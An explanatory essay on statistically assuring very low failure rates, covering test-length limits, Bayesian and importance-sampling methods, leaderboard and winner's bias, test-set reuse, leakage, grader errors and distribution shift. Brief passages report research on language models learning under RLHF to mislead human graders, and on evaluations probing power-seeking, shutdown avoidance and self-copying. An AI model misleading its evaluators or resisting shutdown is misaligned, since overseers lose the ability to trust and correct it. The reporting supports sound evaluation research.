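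Redundancy can lower the error rate, but testing can't establish that redundant versions fail independently when failures are very rare. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each wrong once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. But in the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. To establish independence, a tester would have to show that joint failures are rare enough, which is as hard as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and a tester who then assumed independence would estimate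 the joint rate at about a thousandth of its real value.

### Replies to the 1993 papers

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. A system that receives few inputs per hour can meet a low hourly failure rate with a much higher failure rate per input than a busier system can, and a computer may be able to run through those inputs quickly. They calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.3 years for a system with one input a day and over a million years for one with ten inputs a second. The crossing classifier receives fairly few inputs, but its developers would soon run out of labelled images, and copies of the same images add no information.

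Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. Doubts about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test program judges the outputs correctly then limit the reliability that can be claimed. They also said that this limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect, rejecting a common reading of their earlier paper as setting a universal limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

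Airliners have achieved very low accident rates, but the regulator has to decide on a new type before it enters service, as Strigini (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list. Although most types turn out to be safe, nobody knows at that point whether the new one will be an exception.

Some engineers prefer not to set a numerical target. The avionics guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini criticized in 1993 set none for software errors, because no available method could support one, and based certification on good practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognizing how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Omitting the target seems the weakest option, since the railway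 would still need to know how often to expect a collision. It would be better to design the installation to depend less on the software. For example, British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so other protection had to provide any further reliability the plant needed.

### The driving calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

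To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Google's cars had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015, about 0.5% of the required failure-free distance. By the same formula, a fleet with 100 million driverless miles and no deaths would have an upper bound of 3.0 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. With one death, the bound would be 4.7. A billion miles without a death would lower it to 0.3.

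In the mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and that fleet would cover the 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass use, whereas Jones's 100,000 cars would already be in mass use, with their passengers taking part in the test.

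Injuries are much more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim that driverless cars cause no more injuries than human drivers do. A developer could try to infer the death rate from the injury rate, but this assumes that injury crashes are about as likely to be fatal with a driverless car as with a human driver. There is little reason to expect this, because driverless cars avoid crashes caused by drunk driving and speeding but may cause others by failing to recognize pedestrians.

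### Using only the defensible part of a prior

A Bayesian prior can reduce the amount of testing needed because it acts like test data. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, some priors have exactly the same effect as a million extra hours of failure-free testing, even though that testing was never done. An engineer would have trouble defending a full probability distribution over failure rates, but might be able to defend a single statement about the failure rate.

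Conservative Bayesian inference starts from that statement. Of all the priors that agree with it, the method uses the one that gives the worst answer. Suppose experience with earlier versions of the crossing system justifies 90% confidence that its rate of silent failures on occupied crossings is at most 1 in 10,000. The railway wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. After n images without a silent failure, the confidence in the railway's limit is at least:

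0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at n = 830, compared with 3,000 images under the rule of three, but the engineers have to defend the 90%. The method is so cautious that a clean test sometimes adds no confidence. If the engineers could defend only 90% confidence in the 1 in 1,000 limit itself, the worst prior would put all its probability at or just above that limit, and no number of clean images would raise the 90%.

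Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from a different statement, the probability that software contains no serious faults. Careful review of the design and code can give some confidence in this even if it can't produce a failure rate. If P is the probability that the software is fault-free, and faulty software fails on each demand with probability q, then:

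Pr[no failure in n demands] = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

If the probability P that the software has no faults is 95%, it has at least a 95% chance of never failing, even over a billion flights. Failure-free tests raise this chance by making it less likely that the software is faulty. The conservative method assumes that faulty software fails at whatever rate gives the worst prediction. Under that assumption, after r demands without failure, the probability of another r without failure is at least 98.7%, and of another 10r at least 96.4%. A flat prior on the failure rate would give 50% and 9%.

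Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the gain at roughly tenfold, so n good hours support a prediction of another 10n. Over 1,000r demands, however, the guaranteed probability falls to just above 95%, so the tests add almost nothing to the prior. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 objection still applies to predictions that far ahead.

Rushby and colleagues suggest building the evidence in stages. A new aircraft type starts with a small fleet, so its early flight tests need to support only the first six months of service. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of 10,000 hours of testing to support a first year of 100,000 hours. They report that the safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects this "bootstrapping" if it relies only on tests and accumulated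 experience, but accepts it if there is justified confidence beforehand. Bootstrapping exposes early users to a higher estimated risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable as long as that risk is tolerable from the start. The method also requires future operation to resemble past operation, so a software update or a change in use can invalidate the earlier evidence.

None of this helps much with the crossing classifier. It made 20 errors in its first 2,000 images, so the probability that it is fault-free is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that anyone yet understands how a machine-learning model works internally well enough to justify calling it fault-free. The argument could still apply to the simpler conventional software around the classifier, such as the code that stops trains when the camera sends nothing.

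### Testing more where failures are likely

Developers often have some idea of when a system will fail. Importance sampling lets them test those conditions more heavily and then correct for having done so. If f(x) is the probability of a case in real use and g(x) its probability in the test, the estimated error rate is:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ eᵢ × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here eᵢ is 1 if the system is wrong on case i and 0 if it is right. The weight is the ratio f/g, so an error on a case that the testers made 500 times as common as it is in use counts as 1/500 of an error. The estimate is unbiased as long as the test can include every case on which the system might fail in use.

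Suppose dense fog appears in 0.1% of images at the crossing, and the classifier is wrong on 2% of those foggy images. An ordinary test with 2,000 images would contain about two foggy ones, and the classifier would probably get both right. The developers instead draw 1,000 images from normal operation and another 1,000 from fog alone. Foggy images now make up about half of the test, so each gets a weight of about 0.002 and every other image a weight of about 2. The developers should see about 20 errors on foggy images, which add 20 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.002% to the overall error rate. To measure this contribution equally well with ordinary sampling, they would need about a million images.

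But a single error on a clear day would add 2/2,000 = 0.1% to the estimated error rate, fifty times as much as all the foggy errors together. Even with no clear-day errors, the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 0.3% on the roughly 1,000 clear images. An ordinary test with 2,000 images and no errors would have given a limit of 0.15%. The developers have learned more about fog than they would have from an ordinary test, but less about everything else. This is worthwhile only if they have other reasons to believe that clear-weather errors are very rare.

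*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a method that fits a fast statistical model to simulation results and uses it to choose new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The main test then draws some of its conditions from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal conditions. This "defensive mixture" guards against mistakes in the statistical model. Each result is weighted to correct for oversampling the suspected failure region, and if half the test comes from normal conditions, no weight can exceed 2. The method then uses the weighted results to compute an upper bound on the failure probability. In simulations of a car's adaptive cruise control and of a drone holding its height, it gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing. DNV notes that the bounds depend on how realistic the simulator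 is and on whether the assumed normal conditions are right.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so it offers a kind of evidence that the crossing classifier doesn't. If 100 queries all produce acceptable answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, or 3,000 bad answers in a deployment with 100,000 queries. But some of the 100 queries may have been much more likely than others to produce a bad answer.

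In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mainly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, measure the risk of an unwanted behaviour with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer sampled for that query shows the behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, for one particular answer, compute it directly from the model's word probabilities. The risk in a deployment can come from a single query with a high elicitation probability or from many queries with low ones. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%.

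The forecast depends on how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

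ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that corresponds to Q(n). The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, extend the line to the size of the deployment, and convert the result back into a probability.

If Q(n) is the probability of a bad answer that one query in n reaches or exceeds, then −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. Halving it twice more gives a forecast of at least 1 in 100 for one query in 10,000, and at least 1 in 10 for one query in 100,000. Evaluators who saw no bad answers can therefore still predict that some queries will produce them in a tenth of attempts.

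Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For four Anthropic models, the researchers used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

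| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so 1.0 means a factor of ten. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They point out that such answers may not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended situation.

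Most of the tests with dangerous instructions measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, because that takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the forecasts were right in three quarters of cases about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

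A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 would be useless for showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a million. It can still be a useful warning, because the clean evaluation alone does not show which behaviours are likely to appear first. However, the forecasts had no uncertainty ranges, and a line fitted to ten points can change considerably with a different set of evaluation queries.

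The forecast also goes wrong if the evaluation set misses a separate group of dangerous queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always produces the behaviour. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including it. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them contains no information about the phrase. Attackers who change their queries after seeing the model's answers create the same problem on purpose. Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test either situation. They also could only test forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running close to a billion queries.

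## How to find faults in the test that hide errors

The upper bound of 1.45% on the crossing classifier's error rate holds only if the developers stopped changing the classifier before the test, kept the test images out of the training data and labelled all 2,000 test images correctly. If they didn't do all three, the measured rate can be wrong by more than the bound allows for, and it is usually too low. Adding images doesn't help if they have the same fault.

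### Picking the best of many models

Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the classifier, test them all on the same 2,000 images and report only the best result. Suppose also that all 20 have a true error rate of 1.0% and err independently of each other. Each version makes 20 errors on average, but some will be lucky. If F(k) is the probability that a single version makes k errors or fewer, the best version makes more than k errors only if all 20 do:

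Pr[best version makes more than k errors] = (1 − F(k))^20

This probability is one half when F(k) is 3.4%, which the binomial formula puts at about 12 errors. The best version will therefore typically show an error rate of about 0.6%. A convenient approximation for other cases is:

Average measured rate of the best ≈ p − c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here c is the average of the highest of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.2 for 5 models, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. The exact binomial results for the crossing are:

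| Versions tried | Average measured rate of the best | Chance that its 95% upper bound is below the true 1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.75% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.61% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.49% | 98% |

With 20 versions, the "95%" bound is wrong more than half the time. Developers can fix this by testing the chosen version on new images not used to choose it, where it will make about 20 errors in 2,000. If they can't get new images, they can set aside part of the test set before comparing versions. Otherwise, they can divide the bound's 5% chance of being wrong by the number of versions and compute the bound at 99.75%, which gives about 1.3% for 12 errors. This works only if they count every version they tried, including those they abandoned.

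Versions of the same classifier usually get many of the same images wrong, so their measured error rates differ less by chance. If the measured rates of any two versions have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, the best of 20 would have a measured error rate of about 0.8%.

Choosing the model with the best test score is still sensible when the models really differ, though that score may be a poor guide to the model's real accuracy. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) describes a choice among eight language-model configurations by their accuracy on 64 questions. On average, the winner's measured accuracy was 3.09 points too high, but its real accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best configuration.

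A developer can also get a lucky result by training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper argues that the effect shrinks with the square root of the dataset's size and effectively vanishes by 5,000 cases. But the square-root rule alone would only reduce a gain of 0.016 at 1,900 cases to about 0.010 at 5,000.

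Public rankings of language models have the same problem, with many more competitors. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, and estimated the bias in the top score. They drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, ranked the models on those tasks, and noted how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. The estimated bias was 0.90 percentage points for the two models tied in first place at 79.2%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 times by less than 0.90 points.

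On 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias for the top-ranked model ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, though half-sized tests exaggerate the bias. The correction can't account for models that never appeared on the leaderboard.

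### Results that developers leave out

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test several variants in private and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

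They also tried the practice themselves. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can withdraw the lower score benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the 20-point margin is a 95% limit, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical variants with independent scores would on average score about 20 points too high.

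Private variants also give a company more of the Arena's prompts to train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three.

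Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried, so they can't correct the score directly. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden variants could exist before a published lead no longer holds. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, 27 variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

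Adjusting for the number of variants a developer had tried rarely mattered, because most leads on the leaderboard were too small to begin with. Of 394 claims that one model beats the next, 391 lacked statistical support even if the developer had tried only one variant. One of the other three lost its support if the developer had tried three or more variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of about three standard errors remained supported after every adjustment shown.

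Developers can also select the test conditions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looked at embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. For most of them, the published score was above the median score over a range of plausible prompts. According to the paper, this needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

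*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers some evidence that developers do not tune their models to the benchmarks they publish results for, or report those scores selectively. It compared model capabilities estimated from two groups of benchmarks, those for which at least one leading developer had published a result and those for which none had. Either practice should make models look better on the first group, but the paper found no statistically significant sign of this. The test is coarse, however, because a single published result from any leading laboratory puts a benchmark in the first group. It could easily miss a bias of one or two points on particular benchmarks.

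### Reusing one test set

Reusing a test set is harder to correct for than choosing once among 20 finished models, because each result influences what the developers try next. Suppose the developers keep a change to the crossing classifier because it fixes two test images, then keep another change for the same reason. After a hundred rounds, the classifier may fit features found only in those 2,000 test images.

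*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly using a test set to choose variables can hide errors. The researchers generated cases with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They put 10,000 cases in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set, another name for a test set. An imaginary analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked 500 of them and had them vote on the label. This classifier was right on over 63% of the holdout cases.

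The analyst keeps a variable only if its correlation is at least one standard deviation from zero. The correlations kept have an average size of about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. Over 500 variables, this shifts the vote total by about 7.6 towards the right label, while the total's random variation has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. The shift is therefore 0.34 standard deviations, which makes the vote right 63% of the time. The analyst consulted the holdout set only to check individual variables before using the same set to measure the final accuracy.

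The reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues propose limits what the analyst can learn from each query. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
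4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

With Thresholdout, an analyst whose results mostly hold up can ask an enormous number of questions, because only the results that don't hold up use up the budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels.

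The reusable holdout would be of little use at the crossing. The threshold in the experiment was 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by four percentage points, which is four times the classifier's error rate. The formal guarantee is even less practical here, because for 20 queries, a budget of one and a tolerance of half a percentage point, the constants in the proof require roughly 450 million holdout images. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use. For a system with rare errors, a fresh test set is the better remedy.

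In theory, reusing a test set can cause large errors in measured accuracy. If k models are fixed before a test with n cases, their measured accuracies should all be within roughly √(ln(k)/n) of their true accuracies. If each model can depend on earlier results, the error can grow to about √(k/n). ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark, has 50,000 validation images, so for 1,000 models the two formulas give about 1 and 14 percentage points.

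Results from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, are much closer to the lower figure. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the scores on the private part, which decide the winner, appear only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting to the public part. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or an uneven split. In one, the organizers had divided recordings of brain activity by person.

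One explanation for why reusing a test set does less harm than expected is that competitors build similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they erred independently. A new model that errs on mostly the same images as an old one has few chances to beat it by luck. They calculated that, for models fixed in advance, accounting for similarity allows about four times as many models to be tested with the same statistical guarantee. They also mention other likely reasons, including that analysts often ignore any result that doesn't beat the previous best. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) applies that idea in a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it is clearly better than the competitor's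 last best one.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that competitors can easily overfit public leaderboards. But it illustrates this partly with the competitions that had the largest gaps between public and private scores, and those examples don't show what is typical. Overfitting is a concern when the test set is very small. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organizers acknowledged the risk.

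Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable. A bias of less than one percentage point hardly matters for a classifier that is right 80% of the time. But if a classifier is wrong 1% of the time, a bias of half a point would hide half of its true error rate.

### Leakage and contamination

Leakage means that the training data contain information about the test that the model won't have in use. In the simplest case, the training set contains test images or near-copies of them. If the developers at the crossing shuffle all their video frames before dividing them, frames from the same clip will end up in both the training set and the test set. If a fifth of the test images have such a near-copy and the classifier gets all of those right, a true error rate of 1.25% on new images will be measured as 1.0%.

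Developers can correct this by dividing the data by clip, or by crossing if the classifier will have to work at new crossings. They can also search for near-copies and compare the error rates with and without them. A large difference suggests leakage, although the images with near-copies may be easier to classify.

Leakage is common in science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In their case study of civil war prediction, complex models seemed to do much better than decades-old statistical models. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

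Another way to find leakage is to test a method too simple to have learned the task. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) did this for a drug-discovery benchmark for predicting which molecules will act on a given protein. A few lines of code that only compared molecules for similarity, without any training, scored higher than specialized deep-learning models. The paper concludes that the benchmark rewards memorizing leaked information about the answers.

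With language models, the same fault is usually called contamination, and it is harder to rule out because outsiders can rarely search the training data. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of contamination in the models' answers. It gave models only the description of a software bug and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on bugs from projects used in SWE-bench and 53% on bugs from other projects. Some of that gap may come from general familiarity with famous projects rather than memory of the benchmark's tasks. Either way, the scores probably overstate how well the models would do on unfamiliar code.

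Contamination doesn't always raise scores. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) put test questions into the training data of small language models. With enough other training data, the models could forget even questions they had seen 144 times. Finding a test question in the training data is therefore a reason to measure the effect. Developers can do this by comparing scores on the old questions with scores on new ones written after training ended, though the new questions may also differ in difficulty.

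### Wrong labels and weak graders

Every test needs something to decide whether an answer is right, which may be a label, a program or a person. Let e be the true error rate, f the share of wrong answers that this grader passes, and g the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured error rate consists of the wrong answers it catches plus the right answers it rejects:

Measured error = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)g

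With e = 10%, f = 30% and g = 1%, the test shows 7.0% + 0.9% = 7.9%. Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (measured error − g)/(1 − f − g)

Here the true error rate is 6.9%/0.69 = 10%. The formula works only if f + g is below 1, and the result is sensitive to f. If f were 50%, the same measured 7.9% would mean a true error rate of 14%.

To estimate f and g, someone has to recheck a random sample of both passed and rejected answers more carefully. The share of wrong answers that the grader passes, f, is easy to confuse with the share of passed answers that are wrong. In the example, the grader passes 921 of 1,000 answers, and 30 of those 921 are wrong. A reviewer who rechecks the passed answers will therefore find only about 3% of them wrong, even though the grader missed 30% of the errors.

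The crossing has only two categories, so a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as an error and an error count as correct. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong at random, f and g are both 0.5%, and a true error rate of 1.0% is measured as 1.5%. Random label errors make a good classifier look worse than it is. They are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, including about 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

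Label errors that aren't random can do the opposite. If the people labeling the images tend to overlook dark cars at dusk, the classifier will learn to overlook them too, and the test will count its mistakes as correct. Developers often recheck only the images where the classifier and the label disagree. At the crossing that means 20 images, and rechecking them can only lower the measured error rate. To find mistakes that the labels and the classifier share, developers also need to recheck a random sample of the other 1,980, ideally with better evidence than the original photograph, such as a second camera.

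Tests for computer programs often have a large f, because they run the program on only a few inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, about 80-fold. GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. About 20 of its 39 wrong programs had therefore passed the original tests, so f was at least 50%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) estimated that inadequate tests also inflated reported success rates on SWE-bench Verified, which has larger tasks, by about 6 percentage points.

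SWE-bench Verified also has tests that are too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because such tests make models fail more often, which made a task more likely to be audited. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Overly strict tests raise the measured error rate, while weak tests and contamination lower it, and these effects may not cancel out.

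With human graders, f can change when the model does. Developers commonly train language models to produce answers that people approve of, and people may approve of an answer because it is right or because it is convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer from models before and after this kind of training. People approved of more answers after the training, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the graders accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

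In the example above, a 24-point increase would raise f from 30% to 54% and lower the measured error rate from 7.9% to 5.5%, while the true rate stayed at 10%. A developer who corrected the new result with the old f would get an error rate of about 6.5% and wrongly conclude that training had removed a third of the errors. The recheck that estimates f therefore has to use the new model's answers, and the people doing it need more time or access to the correct answers.

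## How to carry a test result over to the conditions of use

Even a test with correct labels and no leakage gives an error rate for one particular mix of cases. At the crossing, 1,800 of the 2,000 test images of the tracks were taken by day and 200 at night. The classifier is wrong on 9 of the day images (0.5%) and 11 of the night images (5.5%), so its overall error rate is 1.0%. If half of the images in use are taken at night, that rate will be about 3.0%.

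### Reweighting the groups

The 3.0% is a weighted sum over groups of cases:

Operational error rate = Σ w_g × e_g

Here e_g is the error rate in group g and w_g is that group's share of the cases in use. The test's shares give 90% × 0.5% + 10% × 5.5% = 1.0%, while equal shares give 50% × 0.5% + 50% × 5.5% = 3.0%. The shares have to be shares of images, not hours. If it is dark half the time but only a fifth of the trains run in the dark, the error rate is 1.5%.

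The same formula works for the silent failure rate. For selective risk, the weights have to be each group's share of the accepted predictions, because the threshold may flag far more images at night than by day.

An even mix gives the night images five times the weight they had in the test, which included only 200 of them. If the images are independent, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on the night error rate is 8.9%. The measured rate in either group could be too low by chance, so to bound the total error rate, the developers split the 5% chance of error equally between the groups and compute each group's bound at 97.5% confidence. The bounds are then 0.95% for day and 9.6% for night, and their weighted sum gives a bound of 5.3% on the total.

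With the same labelling budget, testing on 1,000 day images and 1,000 night images would have reduced the standard error of the reweighted rate from 0.81 to about 0.38 percentage points. To plan this, the developers would have needed to know the amount of night traffic before they collected the images.

### What reweighting can and can't repair

Distribution shift takes several forms, and reweighting doesn't help with all of them.

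| What changes | Example at the crossing | Does reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of known cases | More trains run at night | Yes, if the shares are known and each group's error rate stays the same |
| The inputs | A scratched lens blurs every image | Only if the test contains enough blurred images |
| The relation between input and right answer | A new rule makes the crossing "not clear" when someone stands beside the tracks | No, the test images need new labels |
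| The kinds of case | A type of vehicle appears that no test image shows | No, there is no error rate to reweight |

When the inputs in use differ from those in the test, the developers can weight the test images to match the conditions of use, as in importance sampling. The error rate for a group, such as night images, can also change if the kinds of images within that group change. If all 200 night images in the test come from dry summer nights, the 5.5% error rate measured on them may not hold on a wet night in November.

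The calculation can still include untested kinds of case if the developers can show an upper limit on how common they are, though that limit is difficult to justify. For example, if such cases make up at most 0.5% of images in use, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to the operational error rate, even if the classifier gets every one wrong.

### Rebuilt image benchmarks

A new test set can differ from the old one even when its makers try hard to repeat the original procedure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. They drew the new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, this meant asking at least ten online workers whether each image showed its intended category.

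Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only about 3 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy: chance, overfitting to the old test images, and a difference between the old and new populations. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after years of tuning on the same images, but models with better old scores lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The difference between populations was therefore the leading explanation, although the experiment couldn't exclude overfitting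 that affects every model equally.

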